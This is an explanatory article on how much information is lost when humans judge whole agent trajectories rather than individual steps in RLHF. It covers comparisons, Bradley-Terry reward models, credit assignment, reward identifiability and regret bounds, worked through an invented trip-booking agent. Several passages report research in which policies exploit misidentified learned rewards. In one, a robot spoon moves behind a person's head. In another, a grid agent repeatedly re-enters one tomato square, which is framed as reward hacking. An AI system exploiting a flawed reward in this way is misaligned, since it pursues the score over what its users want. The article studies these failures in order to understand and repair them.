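# What Information Is Lost When Humans Judge Whole Trajectories Instead of Individual Actions

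## What is the difference between judging a trajectory and judging its actions?

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a website or filling in a form, and looks at the result of each before acting again. People who train an agent, or check one already in use, can judge its whole attempt at a task, called a trajectory, or judge each action separately. A single judgement of the trajectory is quick and takes the final result into account, but it doesn't show which actions were good or bad. Judging every action does show this, but takes much longer.

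The problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Somebody normally has to write the rule that assigns those rewards, but for many tasks nobody knows how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten rule with human judgements. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) sort these judgements partly by granularity, meaning how much behaviour one judgement covers. They write that coarse feedback gives the person more context but leaves the learner to work out which part of the behaviour mattered. Fine-grained feedback is much easier to learn from but often tedious or impractical to give.

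### A trip in six steps

In an invented example, an agent books a business trip in six steps. Each step has an error score for how serious the agent's error was, where 0 means no error.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for flights | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Buy a ticket | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. Book a hotel | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Reserve an airport transfer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Enter the trip in the calendar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
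| 6. Send the traveller an itinerary | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 3 | 2 | 8 |

In run A the agent makes one serious mistake, buying a non-refundable ticket for a traveller who had asked for one she could cancel. In run B every booking is right, but the itinerary names the wrong departure terminal. In run C the agent makes four mistakes, each less serious than the one in run A. It searches only one airline after the traveller asked it to compare several, picks a flight with a long layover when a direct one cost the same, books a hotel an hour from the meeting, and reserves a transfer that keeps her waiting at the airport for two hours. It then completes the last two steps correctly.

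A *step* is one action and the situation in which the agent took it. The situation matters because buying a non-refundable ticket is a mistake only if the traveller wanted a refundable one. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, so run A is a trajectory of six steps. A *segment* is a stretch of consecutive steps from a trajectory, such as the flight, hotel and transfer bookings in run C.

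The *reward* is a number that scores a single step. Here it is the negative of the cost, so the ticket in run A has a reward of −3. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory: −3 for run A, −2 for run B and −8 for run C. The general definition also includes a discount factor, which shrinks later rewards. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, report that methods that split a human verdict into step rewards omit the discount, since the person judging should not have to consider it.

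A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. If the policy has a 30 percent chance of choosing the cheapest ticket regardless of what the traveller wants, runs like A will happen occasionally. Because the policy operates one situation at a time, training must somehow convert a verdict on all six steps into changes at particular steps.

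Wirth and colleagues call this the temporal credit assignment problem: working out how much each step contributed to the overall result. A learner told only that B is better than A has to discover that the ticket in step 2 made the difference, not the choice of hotel. The problem gets harder when the two runs start in different situations. If refundable tickets had already sold out before run A began, the verdict may reflect bad luck more than the policy. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different starting points. This was perhaps too pessimistic, since Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare segments that generally began in different states and found that their method could handle this.

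The last basic term is the *reward model*, a model that learns from human judgements to predict how good a behaviour is. Reinforcement learning can use thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch. So people judge a sample, the reward model learns from their judgements, and the agent trains against the reward model's scores. After a few thousand judged bookings, the reward model could score a booking that no person has looked at. It has to generalise from other examples to fill in whatever the human feedback left out.

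### The forms of feedback

In a *comparison*, a person sees two trajectories or segments and picks the better one. Many systems also let the person say that the two are equally good or can't be compared. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding to compare, because the person can look directly at how each one turned out. Kaufmann and colleagues add that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, because the person can judge one run against the other, though each answer conveys relatively little information.

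A *single overall rating* is one mark for one run, such as three stars out of five or a thumbs-down. The rater has no second run to compare it with and must apply their own standard consistently across sessions. Unlike a simple choice between two runs, a rating can express how bad a run was.

A *step label* is a judgement attached to one step, such as correct or incorrect. Run A would get "incorrect" at step 2 and "correct" at the other five steps. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a trainer gives positive feedback when the character jumps over a skull and negative feedback when it runs into one. A *first-error label* saves effort by recording only the position of the earliest wrong step, or that there is none. For run A, this loses only the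 size of the error. For run C, it records step 1 and omits the three later errors.

In an *intervention*, a person stops the agent or takes over while it is still acting. In a *correction*, the person supplies a better action or continuation. Someone watching run A could halt the purchase and select a refundable ticket. This gives the learner the point where the run went wrong and an example of what to do there. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that corrections require the person to imagine behaviour that has not happened, which is more work than judging behaviour on a screen.

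A *written critique* is free text, such as "The flight times are fine, but she asked for a ticket she could cancel, and this one is non-refundable." This sentence contains the location of the mistake, the reason it is a mistake, and some praise for the rest. How much of this reaches the learner depends on how the text is converted into a training signal. The simplest conversion that Metz and colleagues describe uses a sentiment classifier to score the text as −1, 0 or +1, which would reduce the critique of run A to roughly a thumbs-down.

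*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *outcome supervision*, which trains a model on judgements of the final result only, from *process supervision*, which trains it on judgements of the individual steps. Step labels belong to process supervision. An automatic check that a trip now exists in the booking system is outcome supervision, and all three runs would pass it. A single rating from a person who has read the whole log falls between the two, because it can reflect every step but doesn't judge each one separately.

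Even in grade-school arithmetic, a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues report that, in the best earlier system for which they had figures, 14 percent of the solutions with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step.

Their labelling method also shows that "correct step" can have more than one meaning. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that contained wrong information or that the solver would have to undo to get the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect. By this rule, run A would have five incorrect steps, although the hotel, transfer, calendar entry and itinerary were all fine. The label records whether the work *so far* is sound. This makes sense for a calculation, where an early mistake carries into later lines, but less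 sense for a list of independent bookings.

### From a comparison to a training signal

A reward model needs numbers and a comparison supplies only a choice. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two trajectories it reads:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

Here τ₁ and τ₂ (the Greek letter tau) are the two trajectories, and ≻ means "preferred to". The left-hand side is the probability that a person picks τ₁. R(τ) is the return of a trajectory, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side is the logistic function of R(τ₁) − R(τ₂), an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in returns into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5.

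Runs B and A have returns of −2 and −3, a difference of 1, so the formula predicts that a person will prefer B about 73 percent of the time. Runs A and C differ by 5, so it predicts that a person will prefer A more than 99 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, as Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Comparisons can therefore put runs on a common scale but can't fix where zero lies, so they don't show whether run B was good or only better than run A.

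Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from people's known choices to estimate the unknown returns. The algorithm adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose a person prefers run B to run A. A reward model that predicts equal returns gets a penalty of about 0.69, and one that predicts a return 1 higher for B gets about 0.31. Over thousands of comparisons, reducing the penalty pushes the predicted returns into an order that fits people's choices.

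To get from returns to steps, Christiano and colleagues write each return as a plain sum of step rewards:

$$R(\tau) = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + \dots + r(s_n, a_n)$$

In this sum, s₁ is the situation at the first step, a₁ is the action the agent took there, r is the reward that the model predicts for the pair, and n is the number of steps. The reward model produces a number for every step, although people judged only totals. Their segments were video clips of one or two seconds, so each total covered very little behaviour. According to Lambert, reward models for chatbots usually produce one score at the end of a complete response instead of summing scores for each step.

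The formula allows for human error. It predicts that a person choosing between A and B will pick the worse run about a quarter of the time. When the difference between runs is large, it predicts very few errors, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the predicted preference for run B over run C from 99.8 percent to about 95 percent. These allowances cover mistakes that fall in either direction, but not a mistake that most people make the same way.

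### Aggregation loss and rater bias

When a person judges a whole trajectory, information can be lost at two points, for largely unrelated reasons.

*Aggregation loss* is the information about individual steps that a single verdict on many steps cannot convey, however good the judge. A judge who knows every cost in the table and adds them without error would give run A a total of 3, but would give the same total to a run with three trivial errors of cost 1 each. The total is accurate, but it doesn't show where in run A the bad ticket is.

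*Rater bias* is a systematic gap between a person's verdict and the verdict that weighing every step would give. Someone who vividly remembers the non-refundable ticket and finds nothing comparable in run C might prefer C to A, even though C's total cost is more than twice as high. Metz and colleagues describe one way this can happen, which they call "partial coverage", where a person evaluates an entire episode but has only one salient part of it in mind. They classify it under how informative feedback is, separately from bias, but it still skews the verdict whenever the neglected steps would have changed it.

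Collecting more comparisons may reduce aggregation loss, because other runs contain the same kinds of step in other combinations, but it does not correct a bias that most raters share. If people regularly prefer runs like C to runs like A, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula will learn that four middling errors should be penalized less than one serious error, and extra data from the same people will make it more confident. The formula assumes that, apart from random slips, people choose as though they had added up the steps. Psychologists' findings about remembered episodes make that assumption doubtful.

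Experimenters can distinguish rater bias from aggregation loss when they know the true rewards. Christiano and colleagues ran part of their study with a simulated judge that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. Such a judge has no rater bias, so anything a learner fails to learn from its choices must have another cause, such as aggregation loss or too little data. True rewards are rarely available outside simulations and games, so when a reward model undervalues a good hotel choice, either rater bias or aggregation loss could be the cause.

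Step-level feedback avoids the first problem but loses other information. Wirth and colleagues regard single actions as demanding to judge because a person has to know where an action leads to say whether it was right. A person who judges only the immediate effect produces labels that are hard to trade off against each other across situations. Kaufmann and colleagues report a related concern that people who mark progress at points within a run may favour short-term actions that are easy to judge and fail to convey what they want over the long run. Some errors also arise only from the combination of steps. A flight that lands at 11:30 pm and a hotel whose reception closes at 10 pm can each be a sensible booking, so a person who checks them one at a time will mark both correct, even though the traveller would arrive after reception closes.

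## What can one verdict on a whole trajectory not reveal, even from a perfect judge?

Suppose a judge reads every line of an agent's log, knows how much harm each error did, and adds up the harm correctly. Real people fall short of this, but assuming a perfect judge rules out rater bias, so the only information lost is what disappears when everything is combined into one verdict.

### Counting the bits

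A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits. A comparison of two six-step runs has two possible answers, ignoring ties, so it carries at most 1 bit. A label marking a run's first error has seven possible values, since the error can be at any of the six steps or nowhere, so it carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. Right-or-wrong labels on all six steps have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so they carry at most 6 bits.

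These figures are ceilings because an answer that the learner could have predicted teaches it little. For a pass-or-fail verdict on a run that passes with probability p, the blog post *bits per sample* gives the limit as the entropy of p:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This equals 1 bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. The information in step labels shrinks in the same way. The table gives the average information in bits if the agent gets each of six steps wrong with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

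| Feedback on one run | Ceiling | 10% errors per step | 1% errors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless or not | 1 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| First-error label | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.47 |
| Six step labels | 6 | 2.8 | 0.48 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, a run with any error nearly always has just one, so the first-error label gives almost all the information that six labels would. If errors cluster, for example when a wrong date makes both the flight and the hotel bookings wrong, the six labels predict one another and together give even less information.

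Comparisons can also carry less information than they could because the judge is unsure. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) measures what a robot can learn from a comparison as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the judge's own uncertainty in giving it. For example, if a robot asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, it can't predict the answer, but the person is close to guessing too, so the robot learns almost nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a learner knows that two runs differ by 1 in return but thinks either is equally likely to be better, the judge's choice carries about 0.16 bits. With a difference of 5, it carries about 0.94 bits. A judge who never makes mistakes has no uncertainty to subtract, so the information gained depends only on how predictable the answer was to the learner.

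A single verdict on a long run gives very little information for the amount of behaviour it covers. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks on which an AI agent generates more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and succeeds half the time. One succeed-or-fail verdict on such a task gives less than 1 bit of information per million tokens.

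Yet training on such verdicts works well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, accepts the arithmetic but notes that language models often make strong gains within as few as ten training steps. Its explanation, which it calls speculative, is that the few bits in a verdict all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text prediction concern something else. It adds that this works only for models that can already almost do the task. So the number of bits in a verdict limits what it can convey but doesn't determine which feedback trains best. A comparison can also convey something that six right-or-wrong labels can't. Runs A and B from the business trip each have one wrong step, so the labels can't show which run is better, but a comparison can.

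### Rewards that fit every comparison

Even an unlimited supply of comparisons can leave a question open. To see why, suppose that each step has *features*, numbers that describe it, such as 1 if the agent bought a refundable ticket and 0 if it didn't. Suppose also that a step's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The return is then a weighted sum too, and for two runs the difference is

$$R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2) = w_1\,[F_1(\tau_1) - F_1(\tau_2)] + \dots + w_k\,[F_k(\tau_1) - F_k(\tau_2)]$$

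where F₁(τ) is the first feature added up over the whole run and w₁ is its weight. Since the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this difference, no comparison in the data can separate two sets of weights that give the same difference for every pair of runs.

Suppose that in every recorded run, a booking agent either buys a refundable ticket and texts the traveller, or does neither. The traveller cares about the ticket and is indifferent to the text, so the true weights are (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) credit only the text, while (5, −4) reward the ticket heavily and penalise the text. Under all three, a run with both actions scores 1 and a run with neither scores 0. They therefore predict the same choices, and no number of further comparisons of such runs would distinguish them. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data, so the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. A common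 penalty on large squared weights would pick (0.5, 0.5), which gives half the credit to a text the traveller doesn't value.

The trouble starts when a new policy trains on the learned reward, because it is free to perform one action without the other.

| New behaviour | True reward (1, 0) | Learned (0, 1) | Learned (5, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket and message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket only | 1 | 0 | 5 |
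| Message only | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under (0, 1), an agent can buy the non-refundable ticket, send the text and still get the full reward. Under (5, −4), it learns to skip the text, which is harmless, but it also values the refundable ticket at five times its true worth. If the only way to get a refundable ticket were to accept a badly placed hotel, with a penalty of 2, the learned reward would rise by 3 but the traveller would be worse off by 1.

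In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of failure in simulated robots. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons, labelled using a known true reward. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. In nearly all the example runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position fell together. Unlike the distance, the signed difference keeps falling, into negative numbers, after the spoon passes the mouth. The reward model learned the signed difference. It ranked 97.6 percent of unseen test comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. That policy succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a policy trained on the true reward.

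The result was worse for a robot that scratches an itch, with 92.8 percent accuracy on test comparisons but only 1.3 percent success, compared with 97 percent. The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the good ones, so poor policy training cannot explain the failure. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test runs contained the same coincidences as the training runs. Those coincidences were probably close but not perfect. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from the model's input in a third task, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose slightly. They take this as a sign that the data held some evidence against the wrong reward.

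A small grid world in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) shows the same thing more plainly. An agent should water every tomato plant. Its first visit to a plant waters it, and later visits earn nothing. After 1,800 simulated comparisons, in which runs that reached more tomatoes usually won, a standard reward model had learned to reward *entering* a tomato square. The policy trained on it stayed at a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly.

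### An ambiguity that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some wrong step rewards do no such damage. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step's reward the change in potential that the step brings about:

$$r'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a run of n steps, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

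$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_n)]$$

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \Phi(s_{n+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

This is a telescoping sum. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the return changes by just −Φ(s₁), which depends only on where the run began. Every policy's average return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) established this result, known as potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their version multiplies Φ(sₜ₊₁) by a discount factor, and the sum telescopes in the same way. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), they also showed that no other added reward preserves the best policy in every environment.

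In run A the true step rewards are 0, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0. Suppose the potential is 10 from when the agent has a ticket until the run ends, and 0 otherwise. The step rewards become 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, −10. Someone reading them would conclude that buying the wrong ticket was the agent's best move and sending the itinerary its worst. But the rewards still add up to −3, and every other run that buys a ticket gains and loses the same 10. The best policy is therefore unchanged, although an agent trained on these rewards may learn it more slowly.

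The weights (5, −4) look similar to shaping because they add 4 for the ticket and subtract 4 for the message. But if a run ends without a message, shaping would subtract the 4 at the end, whereas under (5, −4) the agent keeps it. In the undiscounted case, the rewards added by shaping must also sum to zero around any closed loop, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). The reward model in the tomato world failed this test because it rewarded the agent for every return visit.

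*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains after infinitely many comparisons. If the judge compares all possible complete trajectories and errs just as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, two things stay unknown. The first is shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting situations, since comparing runs with different starts would expose any difference. The second is the reward for steps that the agent can never reach in that environment. The ticket-and-message confusion comes from a gap in the data, and it would disappear here because all possible trajectories include some with a ticket and no message.

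Unreachable steps become a problem when the environment changes. If the booking site later adds an option to pay in instalments, the old comparisons contain no information about that option, so its score depends on the learning algorithm's assumptions.

Skalse and colleagues also found that a judge who never makes mistakes reveals less than one who makes them in a predictable way. The frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two runs are in return, whereas perfect choices show only their order. The order isn't enough when results are uncertain. Suppose an agent can choose a plan that always leads to run A, with a return of −3, or a gamble that leads to run B or run C with equal probability and averages −5. The sure plan is better. If run A had a return of −7, the order of the three runs would be the same, but the gamble would be better. The fallible judge's advantage depends on the mistakes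 following the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

### Lucky results and later repairs

A run with a good total can still contain bad steps. Suppose the agent books a trip abroad without checking whether the traveller needs a visa. Nine travellers in ten don't need one, but border officers send the tenth home, which lowers that run's total by 8. Skipping the check therefore lowers the total by 0.8 on average. Yet a judge who correctly adds up what happened will give nine out of ten careless runs the same total as a careful one. The judge could instead score decisions by their expected loss and subtract 0.8 from every careless run. This is fairer, but the learner still sees only a slightly lower total and can't tell which step lowered it.

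A single verdict can also hide a mistake that the agent later repairs. An agent might buy the non-refundable ticket, for a reward of −3, then notice the mistake and cancel within the airline's 24-hour grace period, for a reward of +3. The total is zero, the same as in a run with no mistake. If every wrong purchase in the data ends in a cancellation, the step rewards (−3, +3) and (0, 0) fit equally well, as in the ticket-and-message example. But a reward model that learned (0, 0) assigns no penalty to the purchase, which matters when the agent uses an airline with no grace period.

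Training directly on verdicts spreads these errors. *bits per sample* describes the simplest methods as making everything in a successful run more likely and everything in a failed run less likely. These methods therefore reinforce a skipped visa check in a lucky run as much as the good hotel choice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that long runs often fail for one silly reason, such as a single incorrect tool call, and then all the sound work before it becomes less likely.

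Reward models can make the same mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared runs from their learning agent with runs from a mediocre reference agent that watered only three tomatoes. Early in training, the reference agent usually won, so the standard method gave high rewards to whatever it had done. The learning agent then copied the reference agent and stopped exploring the rest of the grid.

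When a reward model ranks two runs wrongly, training can correct the ranking by raising the preferred run's score or lowering the other's, and the comparison doesn't determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a handwritten reward and added a penalty that favours lowering the rejected run's score. This penalty gave higher and steadier performance than the standard objective in all four of their test environments. The improvement came from an extra assumption that reward errors usually lie in steps that score too high.

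### What other trajectories can restore

Verdicts on *different* runs can recover much of what one verdict omits. In the ticket-and-message example, it is enough to add runs with only the refundable ticket and have the judge compare them to runs with neither action. Under weights (1, 0), the judge would choose the ticket 73 percent of the time, under (0, 1) 50 percent, and under (5, −4) over 99 percent, so repeated comparisons would soon distinguish these weights. Luck also averages out, so across a thousand trips, runs without a visa check will cost more than runs with one. Recovering the information this way may take many comparisons.

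More data helps only if the runs vary in the right way. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage and choosing new queries during learning, so that the judge sees the strange behaviour a partly learned reward produces. A person who sees the spoon go behind the patient's head once can reject that behaviour. Another approach, used in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to have people also record reason labels for the clip they prefer, and to train the reward model to predict those labels as well as the step rewards.

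Comparisons of complete runs never resolve the shaping ambiguity, but Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons of all possible fragments, including single steps, determine the reward of every step that could occur. This again assumes unlimited data and a judge who fits the formula. Other trajectories also don't help much with a question about one particular run. A company that wants to know why its agent stranded a traveller last Tuesday can't rerun that day a thousand times, and it can't tell from a verdict of "bad" on Tuesday's log where to look.

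### Spreading one verdict over the steps

Some methods try to divide a verdict among the steps automatically. The crudest gives each step an equal share, so each step of run A would get −0.5. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses a more informative method. It trains a model on many completed runs to predict the final return from the steps so far, then gives each step the change in the prediction. If the model predicts −1 after the flight search and −3.5 after the ticket, the ticket gets −2.5.

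Tracking how the predicted return changes after each action can expose a lucky error. The prediction drops by 0.8 when the agent skips the visa check, because it reflects how such trips turn out on average, and recovers when the traveller gets through the border. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that dividing a run's return among its actions leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the division is poor, because the total stays the same. A good division makes learning much faster. But the proof requires a known return, which a comparison between runs doesn't provide.

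Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, adapted the idea to comparisons. They assume that people judging a run attend mainly to a few moments that sum it up, and that these are also the moments most useful for predicting what happens next. Their method works as follows:

1. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next situation from the steps so far, processes the run. Its attention weights show how heavily it relied on each step.
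2. The current reward model predicts the run's return.
3. The method divides that return among the steps in proportion to the attention weights, which gives a target reward for each step.
4. The reward model trains on the human comparisons as usual, with an added penalty for straying from the targets.

If run A has a predicted return of −3 and the ticket gets half the attention weight, the ticket's target is −1.5 and the other five steps share the remaining −1.5. Since attention weights are never negative, every target has the same sign as the total. The targets therefore push the blameless hotel booking towards a negative score, and only the comparisons can counteract this.

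Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six robot-arm tasks and three simulated walking and running tasks. They scored each method relative to an agent trained directly on the true reward, with 1 meaning equal performance. On the arm tasks their method averaged 0.66, against 0.53 to 0.56 for four earlier methods. On the walking and running tasks it averaged 0.59, against 0.48 to 0.55, although an earlier method beat it on two of the three. Dividing the credit equally worked about as well as PEBBLE, the method they had built on, or slightly better, so most of the gain came from how their method distributed the credit. On a window-opening task, their method with 20 percent of the labels wrong beat PEBBLE trained on perfect labels.

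All these labels came from the true reward, not from people, so the experiments never tested the assumption about human attention. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different moments important. When they made the penalty so strong that it drowned out the comparisons, the agent learned nothing useful. The attention weights show which moments were eventful, but not what the judge wanted.

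The business trip shows how the assumption could fail. Whether a ticket is refundable has almost no effect on the next five steps, while the flight's date and destination determine the hotel, the transfer and the calendar entry. A world model would therefore rely heavily on the date and destination and hardly at all on the refund terms. The penalty would then spread the blame for run A over choices that were fine. The reward model could still learn from many varied comparisons that the refund terms were what mattered, but the method is meant for situations with only a few comparisons, where the misplaced blame could persist.

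## How much more data does a learner need when only whole trajectories are judged?

With enough varied runs, a learner can recover much of what a single verdict omits. Theorists' estimates of how many runs that takes range from not many more than with step-by-step rewards to exponentially more. The number depends largely on whether the judge gives a score or only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and on which runs the learner sees.

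### Regret and horizon

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in it. The business trip has a horizon of 6. Theorists often measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total return a learner gives up by not following the best policy from the start:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

Here K is the number of episodes, V* is the average return of the best policy, and the other V is the average return of the learner's policy in episode k. If the best booking policy averages −1 and the agent's first policy averages −4, the first trip adds 3 to the regret.

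In most of the results below, regret grows in proportion to √K. A regret of c√K over K episodes averages c/√K per episode, so getting the average below a target ε takes about c²/ε² episodes. Multiplying regret by 10 therefore multiplies the episodes needed by 100. An *upper bound* is a guarantee that a particular algorithm's regret will not exceed a given amount. A *lower bound* is an amount of regret that no algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems of a given kind.

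### One score or one thumb per run

The easiest case is a judge who reports each run's total reward, plus random noise. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat each total as an equation whose unknowns are the step rewards. If a run with a nearby hotel scores 5 and an otherwise identical run with a distant hotel scores 3, the nearby hotel is worth 2 more. When the totals are noisy, least squares finds the step rewards that best fit all the equations.

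Regret still grows with √K under this method. If the learner must also discover how its actions change the situation, the regret bound is about S^{3/2}A√H times the best possible with step rewards, where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. Efroni and colleagues left open how much of that factor is unavoidable. They also warn that the simplest method, which makes every action in a high-scoring run more likely, can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H when good runs are hard to find by chance.

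*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a learner that gets even less feedback, a single bit per episode marking success or failure. The probability of success is a logistic function of a score for the whole run. Regret again grows with √K, but it is multiplied by a factor that can be exponential in the size of the scores.

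Their learner also aims to maximise the chance of success instead of the return, which can change the best policy. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so an agent whose run is going well gains little from extra reward and should play safe, while one whose run is going badly should gamble. The best action then depends on the whole run so far as well as the current situation.

### Cutting a run into segments

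Between one verdict per run and one per step lies a range of options, which Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analysed. They cut each episode into m equal segments and give the learner one judgement per segment. With m = 1 the judge sees whole runs, and with m = H single steps. In the thumbs version, the probability of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward, and the learner's goal is the ordinary return. The regret guarantee then contains the factor

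$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where r_max is the largest size that a single step's reward can have. Du and colleagues also proved a lower bound with almost the same exponent, which holds once the number of episodes is large enough. So a better algorithm can't remove the exponential cost on the hardest problems.

The table shows this calculation for 100 steps with rewards of at most 0.1. The last column multiplies the factor by √m, which also appears in the lower bound.

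| Segments (m) | Steps per segment | Largest segment total | Exponential factor | Factor × √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

The cause is the flat ends of the logistic curve. The proof of the lower bound uses a problem in which the first action determines the reward at every step. For example, the right action might lead to a reward of 0.1 per step and a wrong one to 0.09, which gives totals of 10 and 9 over 100 steps. A judge who gives one thumb per run approves the better run 99.995 percent of the time and the worse one 99.988 percent of the time, so the learner gets almost only thumbs-up whatever it does. If the judge instead gives a thumb for every ten steps, the segment totals are 1 and 0.9, and the approval rates are 73.1 and 71.1 percent.

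Suppose an agent tries both actions equally often and compares their approval rates. With one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per run, it needs roughly 28,000 episodes of each action before the difference in rates is as large as its standard error. With ten ratings per run, it needs about 100. But with a rating for every step, it needs about 800, because the approval rates are then 52.5 and 52.2 percent and each rating is close to a coin flip, which is where the √m comes from. In this example, the best segments are long enough for good and bad behaviour to add up to a visible difference, but short enough to stay on the steep part of the curve.

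The result is quite different when the judge reports each segment's total as a number. Du and colleagues found that m then affects the regret guarantee only through a logarithmic term and doesn't appear in their lower bound. This is because regret depends only on the returns of whole episodes. Suppose each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total for 100 steps then has a standard deviation of 10. If those steps are split into ten equal segments, each segment's score has a standard deviation of about 3.2, but the sum of the scores is as noisy as the single total. The extra scores show where the reward came from, but they hardly improve the estimate of how good a policy is overall. This argument assumes that noise builds up step by step, so it would not apply to a person whose scores are off by about the same amount for a short clip as for a long run.

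Simulations matched both results. In the thumbs experiment, episodes had 100 steps, rewards went up to 0.5, and the algorithms learned for 30,000 episodes. As Du and colleagues reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1, regret rose steeply, and the exponential factor goes from 3.5 to about 72 billion over that range. Actual regret can't grow that much, because an agent can lose at most 100 per episode here, so a factor of this size means that the agent learns almost nothing. In a smaller test of 1,000 episodes with numerical scores, regret stayed almost level.

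### Where to make the cuts

These results cover problems small enough that every situation can be listed in a table. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends them to large problems in which a step's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as in the ticket-and-message example. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the same exponential factor appears in the paper's guarantee and in a lower bound for problems where r_max is at least 0.5. For numerical scores, the upper and lower bounds are both d√(HK), apart from logarithmic terms, which again does not include m.

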